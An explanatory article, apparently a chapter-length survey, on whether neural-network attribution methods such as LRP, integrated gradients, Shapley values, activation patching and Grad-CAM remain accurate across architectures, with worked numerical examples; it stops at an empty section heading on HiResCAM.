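# Whether attribution methods stay accurate when a neural network's architecture changes

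## What attribution methods compute, and what it means to work on any architecture

An attribution method explains a single output of a neural network by giving each input a number for how much it contributed. The inputs may be the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, and the output is usually one score, such as an image classifier's score for "cat". Engineers can draw the numbers as colours over an image to make a heatmap, which helps them check, for instance, whether a medical classifier relies on the tissue in the image or on a flaw in the imaging process. Researchers who study how networks work internally assign the same kind of number to parts of the network, such as single neurons.

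A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers (activations) into another. Its architecture is the type, number and order of those layers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, points out that most of the evidence that these methods work comes from convolutional networks. A different architecture, the transformer, now dominates computer vision. A method that gives accurate attributions on one architecture may give inaccurate ones, or none at all, on another.

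### The linear model, where nobody disagrees

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, using the formula C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. If x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, the predicted capital is $115,000. Multiplying each weight by its input attributes $105,000 to x₁ and $10,000 to x₂, which is exactly how much the prediction would fall if that investment were removed. The weights alone, 1.05 and 10, rank the investments in the opposite order because they measure how much each additional dollar invested would add to the capital.

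On a linear model without an additive constant, all the standard methods attribute to each input its weight times its value. Adding a layer that takes the larger of two numbers can make them disagree. For example, let y = max(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 4, and let zero represent a missing input.

- Setting x₁ to zero lowers y by 1, and setting x₂ to zero changes nothing, so removal gives 1 and 0.
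- Multiplying each input by the derivative of y with respect to it gives 5 and 0, because y follows x₁ alone.
- Adding the inputs one after the other, and averaging over the two possible orders, gives 3 and 2.

Attribution methods can disagree even when each is computed correctly. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they study match the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. One number per input can't represent the inputs' joint effects. The disagreement is also large in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

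### Which layers are close to linear

How much of the linear case still holds depends on the layers. A layer is locally affine if, in a small region around the current input, it multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. Several common layers are locally affine once training is over.

A **convolution** slides a small grid of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The weights are fixed after training, so the layer is affine everywhere. **Average pooling** shrinks an image by replacing each small patch with its mean, which is also a fixed weighted sum. **Maximum pooling** keeps only the largest value in each patch. It is locally affine except at ties, because a small enough change leaves the same position the largest, though a larger change can make another position the largest. The ReLU, the usual nonlinearity in convolutional networks, keeps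 positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it is also locally affine except at zero.

**Batch normalisation** subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a standard deviation. During training it computes both from the current batch of examples. After training it uses stored averages, so it applies a fixed scaling and shift. **Layer normalisation** computes its statistics across the features of one example, both during and after training. Its core is yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator depends on the input, so the layer is not locally affine.

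**Attention**, the central layer of the transformer, isn't either. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) write it as yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ·xᵢ, so each output is a weighted average of the vectors xᵢ that represent the words or image patches. The weights pᵢⱼ come from the softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and the scores depend on the vectors. Each xᵢ therefore affects the output both as one of the vectors being averaged and through its effect on the weights.

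A **skip connection** adds a layer's input to its output. Addition is linear, so the combination is locally affine whenever the bypassed layer is.

A chain of locally affine layers is itself locally affine, so one matrix and one constant exactly reproduce a trained network of convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and batch normalisation around almost any image. A transformer has no such matrix, which is the main reason why methods developed when convolutional networks were standard work less well on it. Attribution is still difficult in convolutional networks, because the region in which the matrix holds can be very small.

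### Gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation

Gradient × input carries weight times input over to any differentiable network. It replaces the weight with the derivative of the output f:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, gives all the derivatives. If the network is locally affine, the attributions sum to the output minus the constant term of the local affine function. That term is zero when the layers have no biases.

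Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works through the layers one at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output score and hand it back towards the input. Each unit k divides its relevance Rₖ among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

Rᵢ = Σₖ (aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ) · Rₖ

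Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight from i to k. If a unit with relevance 10 received 3 from one unit and −1 from another, the rule assigns them relevances of 15 and −5, which still total 10. If it had received 3 and −2.9, the relevances would be 300 and −290, which is why practical versions add a small stabilising term to the denominator. Bach and colleagues define LRP by the requirement that total relevance stay the same from layer to layer. Many rules can meet this requirement, so users of LRP choose one for each layer type.

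Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP with the stabilised rule equals gradient × input when ReLUs are the only nonlinearities. Ali and colleagues rewrite gradient × input as an LRP rule for an arbitrary layer, which lets them check layer by layer where the total attribution changes.

### Attribution to internal components

Activation patching tests parts inside a network more directly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts for a language model, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved value. If the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" shift, the component that produced that activation carries information about the landmark. The two prompts share their language and grammar,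 so patching components that deal only with those has no effect.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a component n as the difference between the patched and the unpatched run:

I(n) = L(clean run, with n set to its value on the other prompt) − L(clean run)

L is the quantity of interest, such as the gap between the scores of two answers. This measurement is the reference for internal attribution, but it takes a lot of compute because every component requires a separate run. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

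Attribution patching replaces the runs with a first-order estimate:

Î(n) = (n on the other prompt − n on the clean prompt) · ∂L/∂n

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component. The formula is again gradient × input, with the change in activation replacing the input. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) treats the whole family together because gradient scores apply in the same way to inputs, activations and parameters.

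The estimate can be far off. For the connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimate explained only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and made the effects look roughly twice as large as they were. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces the error to terms the estimate leaves out. For a change δ in the activation, the largest is ½·δᵀHδ, where H holds the second derivatives of L with respect to the activation. In three model families, the curvature of the full network was between 2 and 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), so the component's own nonlinearity does not govern this term. The accuracy of the estimate at one component depends on all the layers after it, and hence on the architecture.

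Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove the errors either, because they are systematic. In the language model GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) traced 80% of the error to four components, which erred in the same direction from prompt to prompt.

### The requirement

To work on any architecture, an attribution method must give a value on every layer type, that value must be accurate, and accuracy must not fall as layers are added.

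Some methods don't give a value on some architectures. Guided Backpropagation, for example, modifies the gradient at ReLUs and is not defined for other nonlinearities, so Ancona and colleagues left it out of their comparison across architectures. LRP needs a new rule for each new layer type. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason for not covering such methods. Another is that their results can depend on how a programmer implements the network.

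An attribution method can also return a wrong value without the code reporting an error. At each nonlinearity, the stabilised LRP rule amounts to multiplying by the ratio of the nonlinearity's output to its input. For a ReLU, this ratio equals the slope. The sigmoid, an S-shaped nonlinearity, outputs 0.5 at zero, so an input of 0.01 gives a ratio of about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues tested the rule on handwritten digits, using convolutional networks with different nonlinearities. In the sigmoid network, the attributions were concentrated on a few pixels and were no longer meaningful.

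Small losses compound with depth. A method that lost 5% of the score at every layer would retain 60% after ten layers and 8% after fifty, so a test on a shallow network would hardly reveal the problem.

One practical reason to want all this is to compare models. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) computed heatmaps for two convolutional classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and used the heatmaps' compressed file sizes as a rough measure of their detail. From VGG-16 to ResNet-50, the LRP heatmaps grew by 60%, from 1,828 to 2,928 bytes. Those from integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients between a reference input and the actual one, grew by 3%, and those from covering up patches of the image did not grow. The LRP increase probably comes from the method, because LRP also did worse on ResNet-50 in a removal test, which Samek and colleagues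 attributed to the network's less explicit structure. Someone with only the LRP heatmaps might instead conclude that ResNet-50 uses more scattered evidence.

Another reason is that people reuse explanation tools on new architectures, which appear faster than anyone can validate the tools on them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* found that rankings of methods on convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers.

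The most serious reason is that an artefact of the method can be mistaken for a property of the network. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that gradient attribution may systematically overlook the components responsible for generalisation, in which case an engineer who pruned the parts rated unimportant would remove the wrong ones. The evidence comes from four-layer transformers trained on sorting and reversing sequences, and it is not yet known how far it extends to large models.

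The literature has no single named axiom for this requirement. The closest concept is what Samek and colleagues call applicability, the range of models on which a method will run, but this covers only whether the method produces a value. None of the usual axioms that Sarpong and Commey list concerns layer types. Implementation invariance also comes close. It requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions, but it does not guarantee that those attributions are correct for either network.

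"Architecture robustness" is a serviceable name for staying accurate across architectures, but in explainability research "robustness" usually means that a heatmap changes little when the input changes little. The two properties are independent. A method that returned the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly stable but useless on every architecture. An accurate method will produce heatmaps that change sharply after small input changes if the network's own behaviour does.

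### Three yardsticks for accuracy

Measuring an attribution method's accuracy requires correct attributions to compare its output with. None are available for a large network, because even an expert would have to already understand how the network decides to write them down. Researchers therefore use substitutes for the correct attributions.

**Completeness**, also called conservation, requires the attributions to sum to the output, or to the output's difference from a baseline. If they don't, the method has left out part of that amount or added to it. The check takes little compute, needs no human judgement, and can be applied to each layer separately to find where a method goes wrong. But it constrains only the total, so a method can pass and still assign the output to the wrong pixels. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample that divides the output among the inputs in proportion to the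 absolute size of their contributions. The attributions sum correctly, but they all have the same sign, so evidence against "cat" counts as evidence for it.

**Agreement with interventions** compares attributions with what happens when the network's input or activations are changed. The common version for images is pixel-flipping, which removes pixels in order of attributed importance and measures how fast the network's score falls. But removing pixels also adds a pattern of blanks, which can itself change the network's answer. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce a case in which experimenters blanked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50 then classified it as a crossword puzzle or a cliff dwelling, apparently because of the pattern of blanks, while a vision transformer kept its answer or gave a sensible alternative. The same test can therefore make an attribution method look worse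 on ResNet-50 than on a transformer because of how each network responds to the blanks.

Activation patching avoids blanks by inserting values that the model produced, but its results still depend on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that is active only if both A and B are. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run reveals all three, since corrupting any one breaks the behaviour. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run reveals only C, because repairing A leaves B broken. If C needs only one of A and B, the first method reveals only C and the second reveals all three. Real models contain such redundancy. When an experimenter disables an important attention head, backup heads can compensate for about 70% of the lost effect, so the head looks less than a third as important as it was. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware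 Backpropagation* (2025) argues more generally that patching components one at a time ignores their interactions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as unsolved whether perturbations can avoid pushing a model outside the conditions of its training. An intervention therefore gives the exact effect of one particular change, which is not a full measure of a component's importance.

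**Localisation of the object** compares the heatmap with a box that a person has drawn around the object. A typical procedure keeps the region above 20% of the heatmap's maximum, draws the tightest box around its largest connected part and counts a success if the two boxes overlap by at least half. Mucsányi and colleagues object that the human box depends on the image and its label, not on the network. A classifier may recognise a car by the road beneath it, in which case an accurate heatmap would highlight the road and fail the test, while a method that only outlined objects would pass. This is the weakest evidence of accuracy among the three measures, though a sudden drop in the score on one architecture is still worth investigating.

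Researchers can get closer to a known correct answer by planting a cue in the training images. In an experiment that Mucsányi and colleagues describe, researchers printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and varied how often the captions were wrong. A network trained on captions that are always correct is likely to use them, while one trained on unreliable captions has to use the picture. The experimenters therefore know roughly which part of the image an accurate heatmap should highlight, but only for the cue they planted.

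## Integrated gradients and Shapley values: methods defined by the function alone

Networks with quite different layers can compute the same function from inputs to outputs. The most direct way to make an attribution method work on any architecture is to use only this function, so that the method needs no special rule for pooling or attention. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are the best-known methods of this kind.

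### Integrated gradients

Gradient × input uses the derivative at a single point, the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the derivative along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For images, the baseline is usually a black image, so the picture fades in as α goes from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each pixel's average derivative during the fade-in by the pixel's total change.

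The averaging deals with saturation, where increasing an input raises the output at first and then has no further effect. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. The output rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 2, and x is the only possible cause. But the derivative at x = 2 is 0, so gradient × input attributes nothing to x. Along the line from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is ½, so integrated gradients attributes 2 × ½ = 1 to x.

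Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)). By the chain rule, g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the partial derivatives taken at x′ + α(x − x′). Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. For this to work, f must be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which is true of networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids, pooling, softmax and layer normalisation.

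Integrated gradients is implementation invariant because its formula contains only derivatives of f, which are the same for every network that computes f. Sundararajan and colleagues could therefore apply it without modification to an image classifier, a recurrent translation system and a network that reads molecules as graphs. In a molecular network, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. A flaw in the network's design had prevented it from distinguishing them.

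### Why finite differences depend on the layers

DeepLIFT, an older method, handles saturation differently. It runs the network on the input and on the baseline. At each nonlinearity it replaces the derivative with a finite-difference ratio, the change in output divided by the change in input, and it multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers. On the saturation example it also gives 1. However, its answer can depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks:

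- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in whether the 1 is subtracted after or before the first ReLU. When x₁ is at least 1, the order makes no difference, and when x₁ is less than 1, both networks output 0, so they compute the same function. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 1 and the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are as follows.

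| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, constants take no share | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Gradient × input | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

In network B, the inner ReLU on x₁ has slope 1 for the last two thirds of the line from baseline to input, and the outer ReLU has slope 1 for the last half. Both therefore have slope 1 for half of the line, and integrated gradients attributes 3 × ½ = 1.5 to x₁. DeepLIFT uses a ratio of ⅔ for the inner ReLU and 1 for the outer one, whose input and output are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the network's input. It therefore attributes 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 to x₁. The outer ratio is calculated only from those endpoints, so it doesn't account for the outer ReLU's input falling below zero before it rises to 1.

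Integrated gradients multiplies the derivatives at each point and then averages the products. DeepLIFT in effect averages within each layer and then multiplies the averages, which generally gives a different number. By the chain rule, derivatives at one point multiply correctly through any arrangement of layers. The rule also holds for finite differences along a single chain of numbers, where the intermediate changes cancel, but it can fail when several inputs feed into one unit.

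*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists both DeepLIFT and LRP as violating implementation invariance, but whether LRP does depends on the variant. If constants such as the −1 above keep a share of the relevance, LRP on a ReLU network equals gradient × input, and the two networks get the same attributions again.

DeepLIFT also has a problem with layers that multiply activations together. Ancona and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), which resembles the gates in recurrent networks. At (3, 1), the function's value is 2. DeepLIFT, in the form they analyse, attributes 2 to each input, for a total of 4, while integrated gradients attributes 4/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂.

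### The Shapley value and occlusion

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among the members. To apply it to a network, set every input to its baseline value, then restore the inputs one at a time in a random order and record how much the output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(S and i restored) − f(S restored) ]

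Here d is the number of inputs and S runs over all sets of inputs that exclude i. The weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In every order the changes add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the averages do too. The method uses only the model's outputs, not its derivatives, so it also works on models such as decision trees.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are both complete and implementation invariant, but they can give different attributions. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes 1 to the first number and 0 to the second, while the Shapley value attributes ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

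They claimed that only path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy a short list of axioms (implementation invariance, completeness, linearity, and zero attribution to unused inputs). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) found that the proof relies on a theorem about costs that never fall as demand rises. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so the theorem does not apply, and the claim as stated is false. The paper repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no attribution may be negative if the function never decreases on the way from baseline to input. Even then, the axioms allow any average over paths on which no input reverses direction, including the Shapley value.

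The main obstacle to using the Shapley value is the amount of computation it requires. For a network with d inputs, an exact calculation runs the network on all 2ᵈ combinations of restored inputs, which is about a million combinations for 20 inputs. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 inputs, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that the problem is intractable for ReLU and sigmoid networks even with one fixed baseline, so a shortcut that works in general is unlikely. In practice, engineers estimate the value by sampling random orders in which to restore the inputs, which takes d runs per order.

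*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds instead. Its algorithm splits the combinations into groups and bounds an input's effect within each group by passing intervals or linear bounds through the layers. It finishes in one step on a linear model and can finish early on a ReLU network, but takes exponential time in the worst case. The amount of computation this method needs depends on the layers, even though the Shapley value itself does not.

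Versions of the Shapley value differ in what they put in place of a missing input. The version above uses a baseline. Another averages the output over training examples that match the current input on the restored features, so it depends on the data as well as the function. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this second version can credit a feature the model never uses. In one example, the model computes y², and a rare data point has x = 5 and y = 5. Either value is enough to identify the point, so x and y each receive 11.25. The second version also gave non-zero attributions to seven features that had no influence on the predictions of a ten-feature linear model of diabetes progression. The baseline version gave those features zero.

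**Occlusion** is a much cheaper intervention. It sets one input to the baseline, usually zero or a grey patch, and measures how far the output falls:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to the baseline)

Removing one input at a time takes d + 1 runs and works on any architecture. It uses only the Shapley orders in which i comes last, so it is not complete. For x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), removing either input lowers the output by 1, so the attributions total 2 although the output is 1. Redundant inputs can all receive zero attribution.

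Ancona and colleagues compared occlusion with integrated gradients on a network that recognises handwritten digits, by deleting pixels in order of attribution. Occlusion's ranking changed the output faster for roughly the first 20 pixels, and integrated gradients' ranking changed it faster after that. This fits the definitions, since occlusion measures the effect of each pixel alone and integrated gradients changes all the pixels together. When occlusion uses grey patches, the result also depends on the patch size. On the image classifier Inception V3, only larger patches produced a heatmap focused on the main subject.

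### Baselines, integration steps and unfamiliar inputs

Integrated gradients explains the difference between a network's output at the input and its output at a baseline, so changing the baseline changes what is explained. For x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives ½ to each input, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Both pairs of attributions satisfy completeness, because they sum to the difference in output. With a black baseline, every black pixel receives zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the network uses the colour black to recognise a blackbird.

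Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a network output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, word vectors set to zero. Several baselines can meet this description and give different results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored integrated gradients on the convolutional network ResNet18 by inserting and deleting pixels. The score, where higher is better, was 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image.

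The best baseline can also depend on the architecture, so a baseline tuned on one network may not suit another. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve baselines with a variant of integrated gradients and found no consistent pattern across two backbones. On one of its measures, a random-noise baseline did better than a zero baseline on the transformer EVA-02 (0.618 against 0.591) but worse on the convolutional ResNet101 (0.455 against 0.489).

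A common response is to average over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes versions that draw the baselines from the training data or from a domain-specific source, such as background events in particle physics. This reduces the influence of any one baseline, but someone still has to choose the collection of baselines.

Computers also have to approximate the integral with a finite sum. In the saturation example, using one step at the end of the line is the same as gradient × input and gives 0. Five equal steps give 0.8, and 51 give 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though their translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

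The number of steps varies widely between models. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a graph-based weather model, four steps recovered 99.42% of the change in predicted temperature. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of a language model's uncertainty, used 512 steps for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations.

Completeness helps check for this error. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the summed attributions and the true output difference equals the numerical error of the integral for the total. Errors on individual inputs can cancel, so a small gap does not prove that each attribution is right. *IG-Lens* (2026), which attributes outputs to the layers of a transformer, removes the gap by crediting each step with the measured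 change in output instead of the gradient.

Adding steps does not help if the points on the line are unlike any real data. A vector halfway between a word's vector and zero usually corresponds to no word, so the network has not been trained on it. The Shapley value and occlusion have the same problem because they combine parts of the input with parts of the baseline. If two features are always equal in the data, restoring only one creates an input that never occurs. Some variants of integrated gradients follow a curved path that adapts to the model's gradients, which keeps them complete but divides the total differently.

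### Attribution between hidden layers

Researchers who study a network's internals also want to know how strongly a feature in one layer influences a feature in the next. They can treat the computation between the two layers as the function and apply integrated gradients from a baseline activation to the actual one.

One argument for doing so is that hidden activations have no natural set of axes. A straight line between two activations is the same in any coordinate system, whereas restoring one coordinate at a time, as the Shapley value does, follows a different path in each. Integrated gradients can also require less computation. Using ablation (switching components off) to measure how much each connection between two layers of d features matters to the output takes about d² runs, while integrated gradients needs a number of backward passes proportional to d times the number of steps. For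 a single connection, though, ablation requires less computation.

Critics doubt that completeness is worth having. They argue that there may be no sensible way to divide the total among features that interact. They also see no reason why the derivative near a distant baseline should matter. Defenders reply that attributions with no fixed total have no meaningful scale.

Baselines are also a problem here, because those of successive layers may not match. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, and a layer's output at the mean input is generally not its mean output. When the baselines do not match, attributions from one layer to the next cannot be combined into a consistent account of the whole network.

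In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) applied integrated gradients separately to the attention part and the fully connected part of each layer in BERT, a transformer for text. They multiplied the results and compared the product with integrated gradients for the whole layer. Each set of attributions sums to one. With a zero baseline for the whole layer, the smallest distance between the two sets was 0.77, where 0 is perfect agreement. Averaging within each part before multiplying is the same step that makes DeepLIFT depend on the layers. Some of the gap may also come from reducing each output vector to its length. The choice of baseline mattered much more for the attention part than for the fully connected part, where the two best choices differed by about 0.001.

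Conductance avoids mismatched baselines by keeping the path in the input. As the image fades in, each hidden neuron's activation Hⱼ changes, and the method adds up the effect of those changes on the output:

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂Hⱼ) · (dHⱼ/dα) dα

In a network where every connection runs from one layer to the next, the conductances of the neurons in each layer sum to f(x) − f(x′). Lundstrom and colleagues tested conductance by removing neurons from the convolutional network ResNet-152. In an early convolutional layer, removing the neurons with the highest average conductance first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, while removing those with the lowest first generally preserved it better than random removal. In the second-to-last layer, which is fully connected, the order of removal made little difference, perhaps because importance was spread evenly over the neurons.

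In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) divide the total further, among the individual chains of neurons from input to output. In a small digit classifier, they examined a neuron that was very active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". The 16,384 chains from it to that score included large positive and negative contributions that cancelled, so a neuron's conductance can be complete without showing most of what the neuron does.

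### What implementation invariance guarantees

If an engineer merges two layers of a network or splits one without changing the function it computes, an implementation-invariant method gives the inputs the same attributions, apart from rounding and integration error. This guarantee does not cover attributions to hidden neurons, because they are part of the implementation and two equivalent networks may have different numbers of them.

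The condition also requires the functions to agree on every input the method evaluates. Two classifiers that give identical scores on all real photographs may score the faded copies used by integrated gradients differently, and the method can then produce different attributions for the same prediction.

When an engineer replaces a convolutional network with a transformer, the function changes, and the axiom no longer constrains how the two sets of attributions should compare. Accuracy depends on how each function behaves between baseline and input. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that if a network's gradient changes smoothly, a small change in the input changes integrated gradients at most proportionally. They also show that this bound can fail for networks with ReLUs or maximum operations. In tests by Ancona and colleagues, integrated gradients predicted the effect of removing pixels well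 on small digit classifiers. On the much deeper Inception V3, integrated gradients and the other gradient-based methods often failed to predict even whether the score would rise or fall.

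## Pooling layers: Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value treat a network as a single function and usually need many runs to explain one output. Several popular methods also use values from inside the network, so they need only one or two forward passes and one backward pass, but their accuracy can depend on the network's layers. This dependence is easy to see in pooling layers, because both kinds of pooling are simple enough to work through by hand.

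### Average pooling and class activation maps

Many convolutional classifiers, including ResNets and DenseNets, end in the same two steps. The convolutional part produces a stack of feature maps, which are small grids of activations. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean, and a linear layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the means. If each feature map Aᶠ has D cells, the score is

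s = Σ_f wᶠ · (1/D) Σ_d Aᶠ_d + b

Class activation mapping (CAM) explains this score with a grid of the same size as the feature maps. It applies the final weights to the individual cells instead of the means:

CAM_d = Σ_f wᶠ · Aᶠ_d

The formula needs one weight per feature map, so it works only on networks that end this way. Grad-CAM extends it to other convolutional networks by computing a weight from the gradient. It takes the derivative of the score with respect to every cell and averages the derivatives over each map:

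αᶠ = (1/D) Σ_d ∂s/∂Aᶠ_d

Grad-CAM_d = Σ_f αᶠ · Aᶠ_d

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging:

HiResCAM_d = Σ_f (∂s/∂Aᶠ_d) · Aᶠ_d

This is gradient × input with the feature maps in place of the pixels. To display any of these grids, users normally set negative cells to zero, rescale the rest to between 0 and 1, and enlarge the grid to match the image.

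On a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same picture after rescaling. The derivative of the score with respect to any cell of map f is wᶠ/D, because the pooling divides by D and the linear layer multiplies by wᶠ. This derivative is the same for every cell, so its average over the cells, αᶠ, is also wᶠ/D. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore both equal CAM divided by D, and the rescaling removes that factor. Before rescaling, the cells of the Grad-CAM or HiResCAM map sum to s − b, and each cell's value is exactly what it added to the score.

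### Removing the pooling layer

Some networks have no global average pooling and connect every cell directly to the linear layer. Each cell then has its own weight, and the score is

s = Σ_f Σ_d wᶠ_d · Aᶠ_d + b

The derivative with respect to a cell is now wᶠ_d. HiResCAM multiplies this derivative by the cell's activation, which gives exactly the terms the network adds. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights of a map with their mean before multiplying.

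If a single feature map has two cells with activations (2, 1) and final weights (−1, 4), and there is no bias, the score is −2 + 4 = 2 and the true contributions are (−2, 4). Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1.5 and returns (3, 1.5). After the usual rescaling, HiResCAM shows the cells as (0, 1), while Grad-CAM shows them as (1, 0.5), so the cell that lowered the score appears brightest in the Grad-CAM picture.

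The Grad-CAM values also sum to 4.5 instead of 2. For each feature map, the correct total minus the Grad-CAM total is D times the covariance between the weights and the activations, here 2 × (−1.25) = −2.5. Global average pooling gives every cell of a map the same weight, so the covariance is zero. Without this pooling, the linear layer can learn that a feature counts in favour of a class in one part of the image and against it in another. Grad-CAM can't represent this, because it can only scale a whole feature map or reverse its sign. The same problem arises in earlier layers of a ResNet, where the derivatives generally differ from cell to cell.

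Draelos and Carin measured the difference between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlines of objects from 20 classes. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling, because with the pooling both methods would have produced the same map. On 1,449 test images, Grad-CAM was wrong for every class on both networks. The average distance between its map and the locations the network used ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet. The distance for HiResCAM was 0 by definition, because the test uses HiResCAM's map as the correct one.

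Grad-CAM nevertheless outlined objects better. The overlap between the highlighted region and the object, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together, was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet. Draelos and Carin also collected 3,750 judgements from 42 online workers, who compared pairs of maps without knowing which method had produced them. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often chose the Grad-CAM map as the one focused on the object.

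A person choosing between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM by eye, or by a localisation score, would therefore tend to pick Grad-CAM, which misrepresents the network's computation. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging the gradients spreads Grad-CAM's highlight beyond the cells the network used, so it covers more of the object. In medical images, averaging can also move the highlight to the wrong organ. For two lung abnormalities on chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

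### How far HiResCAM's guarantee extends

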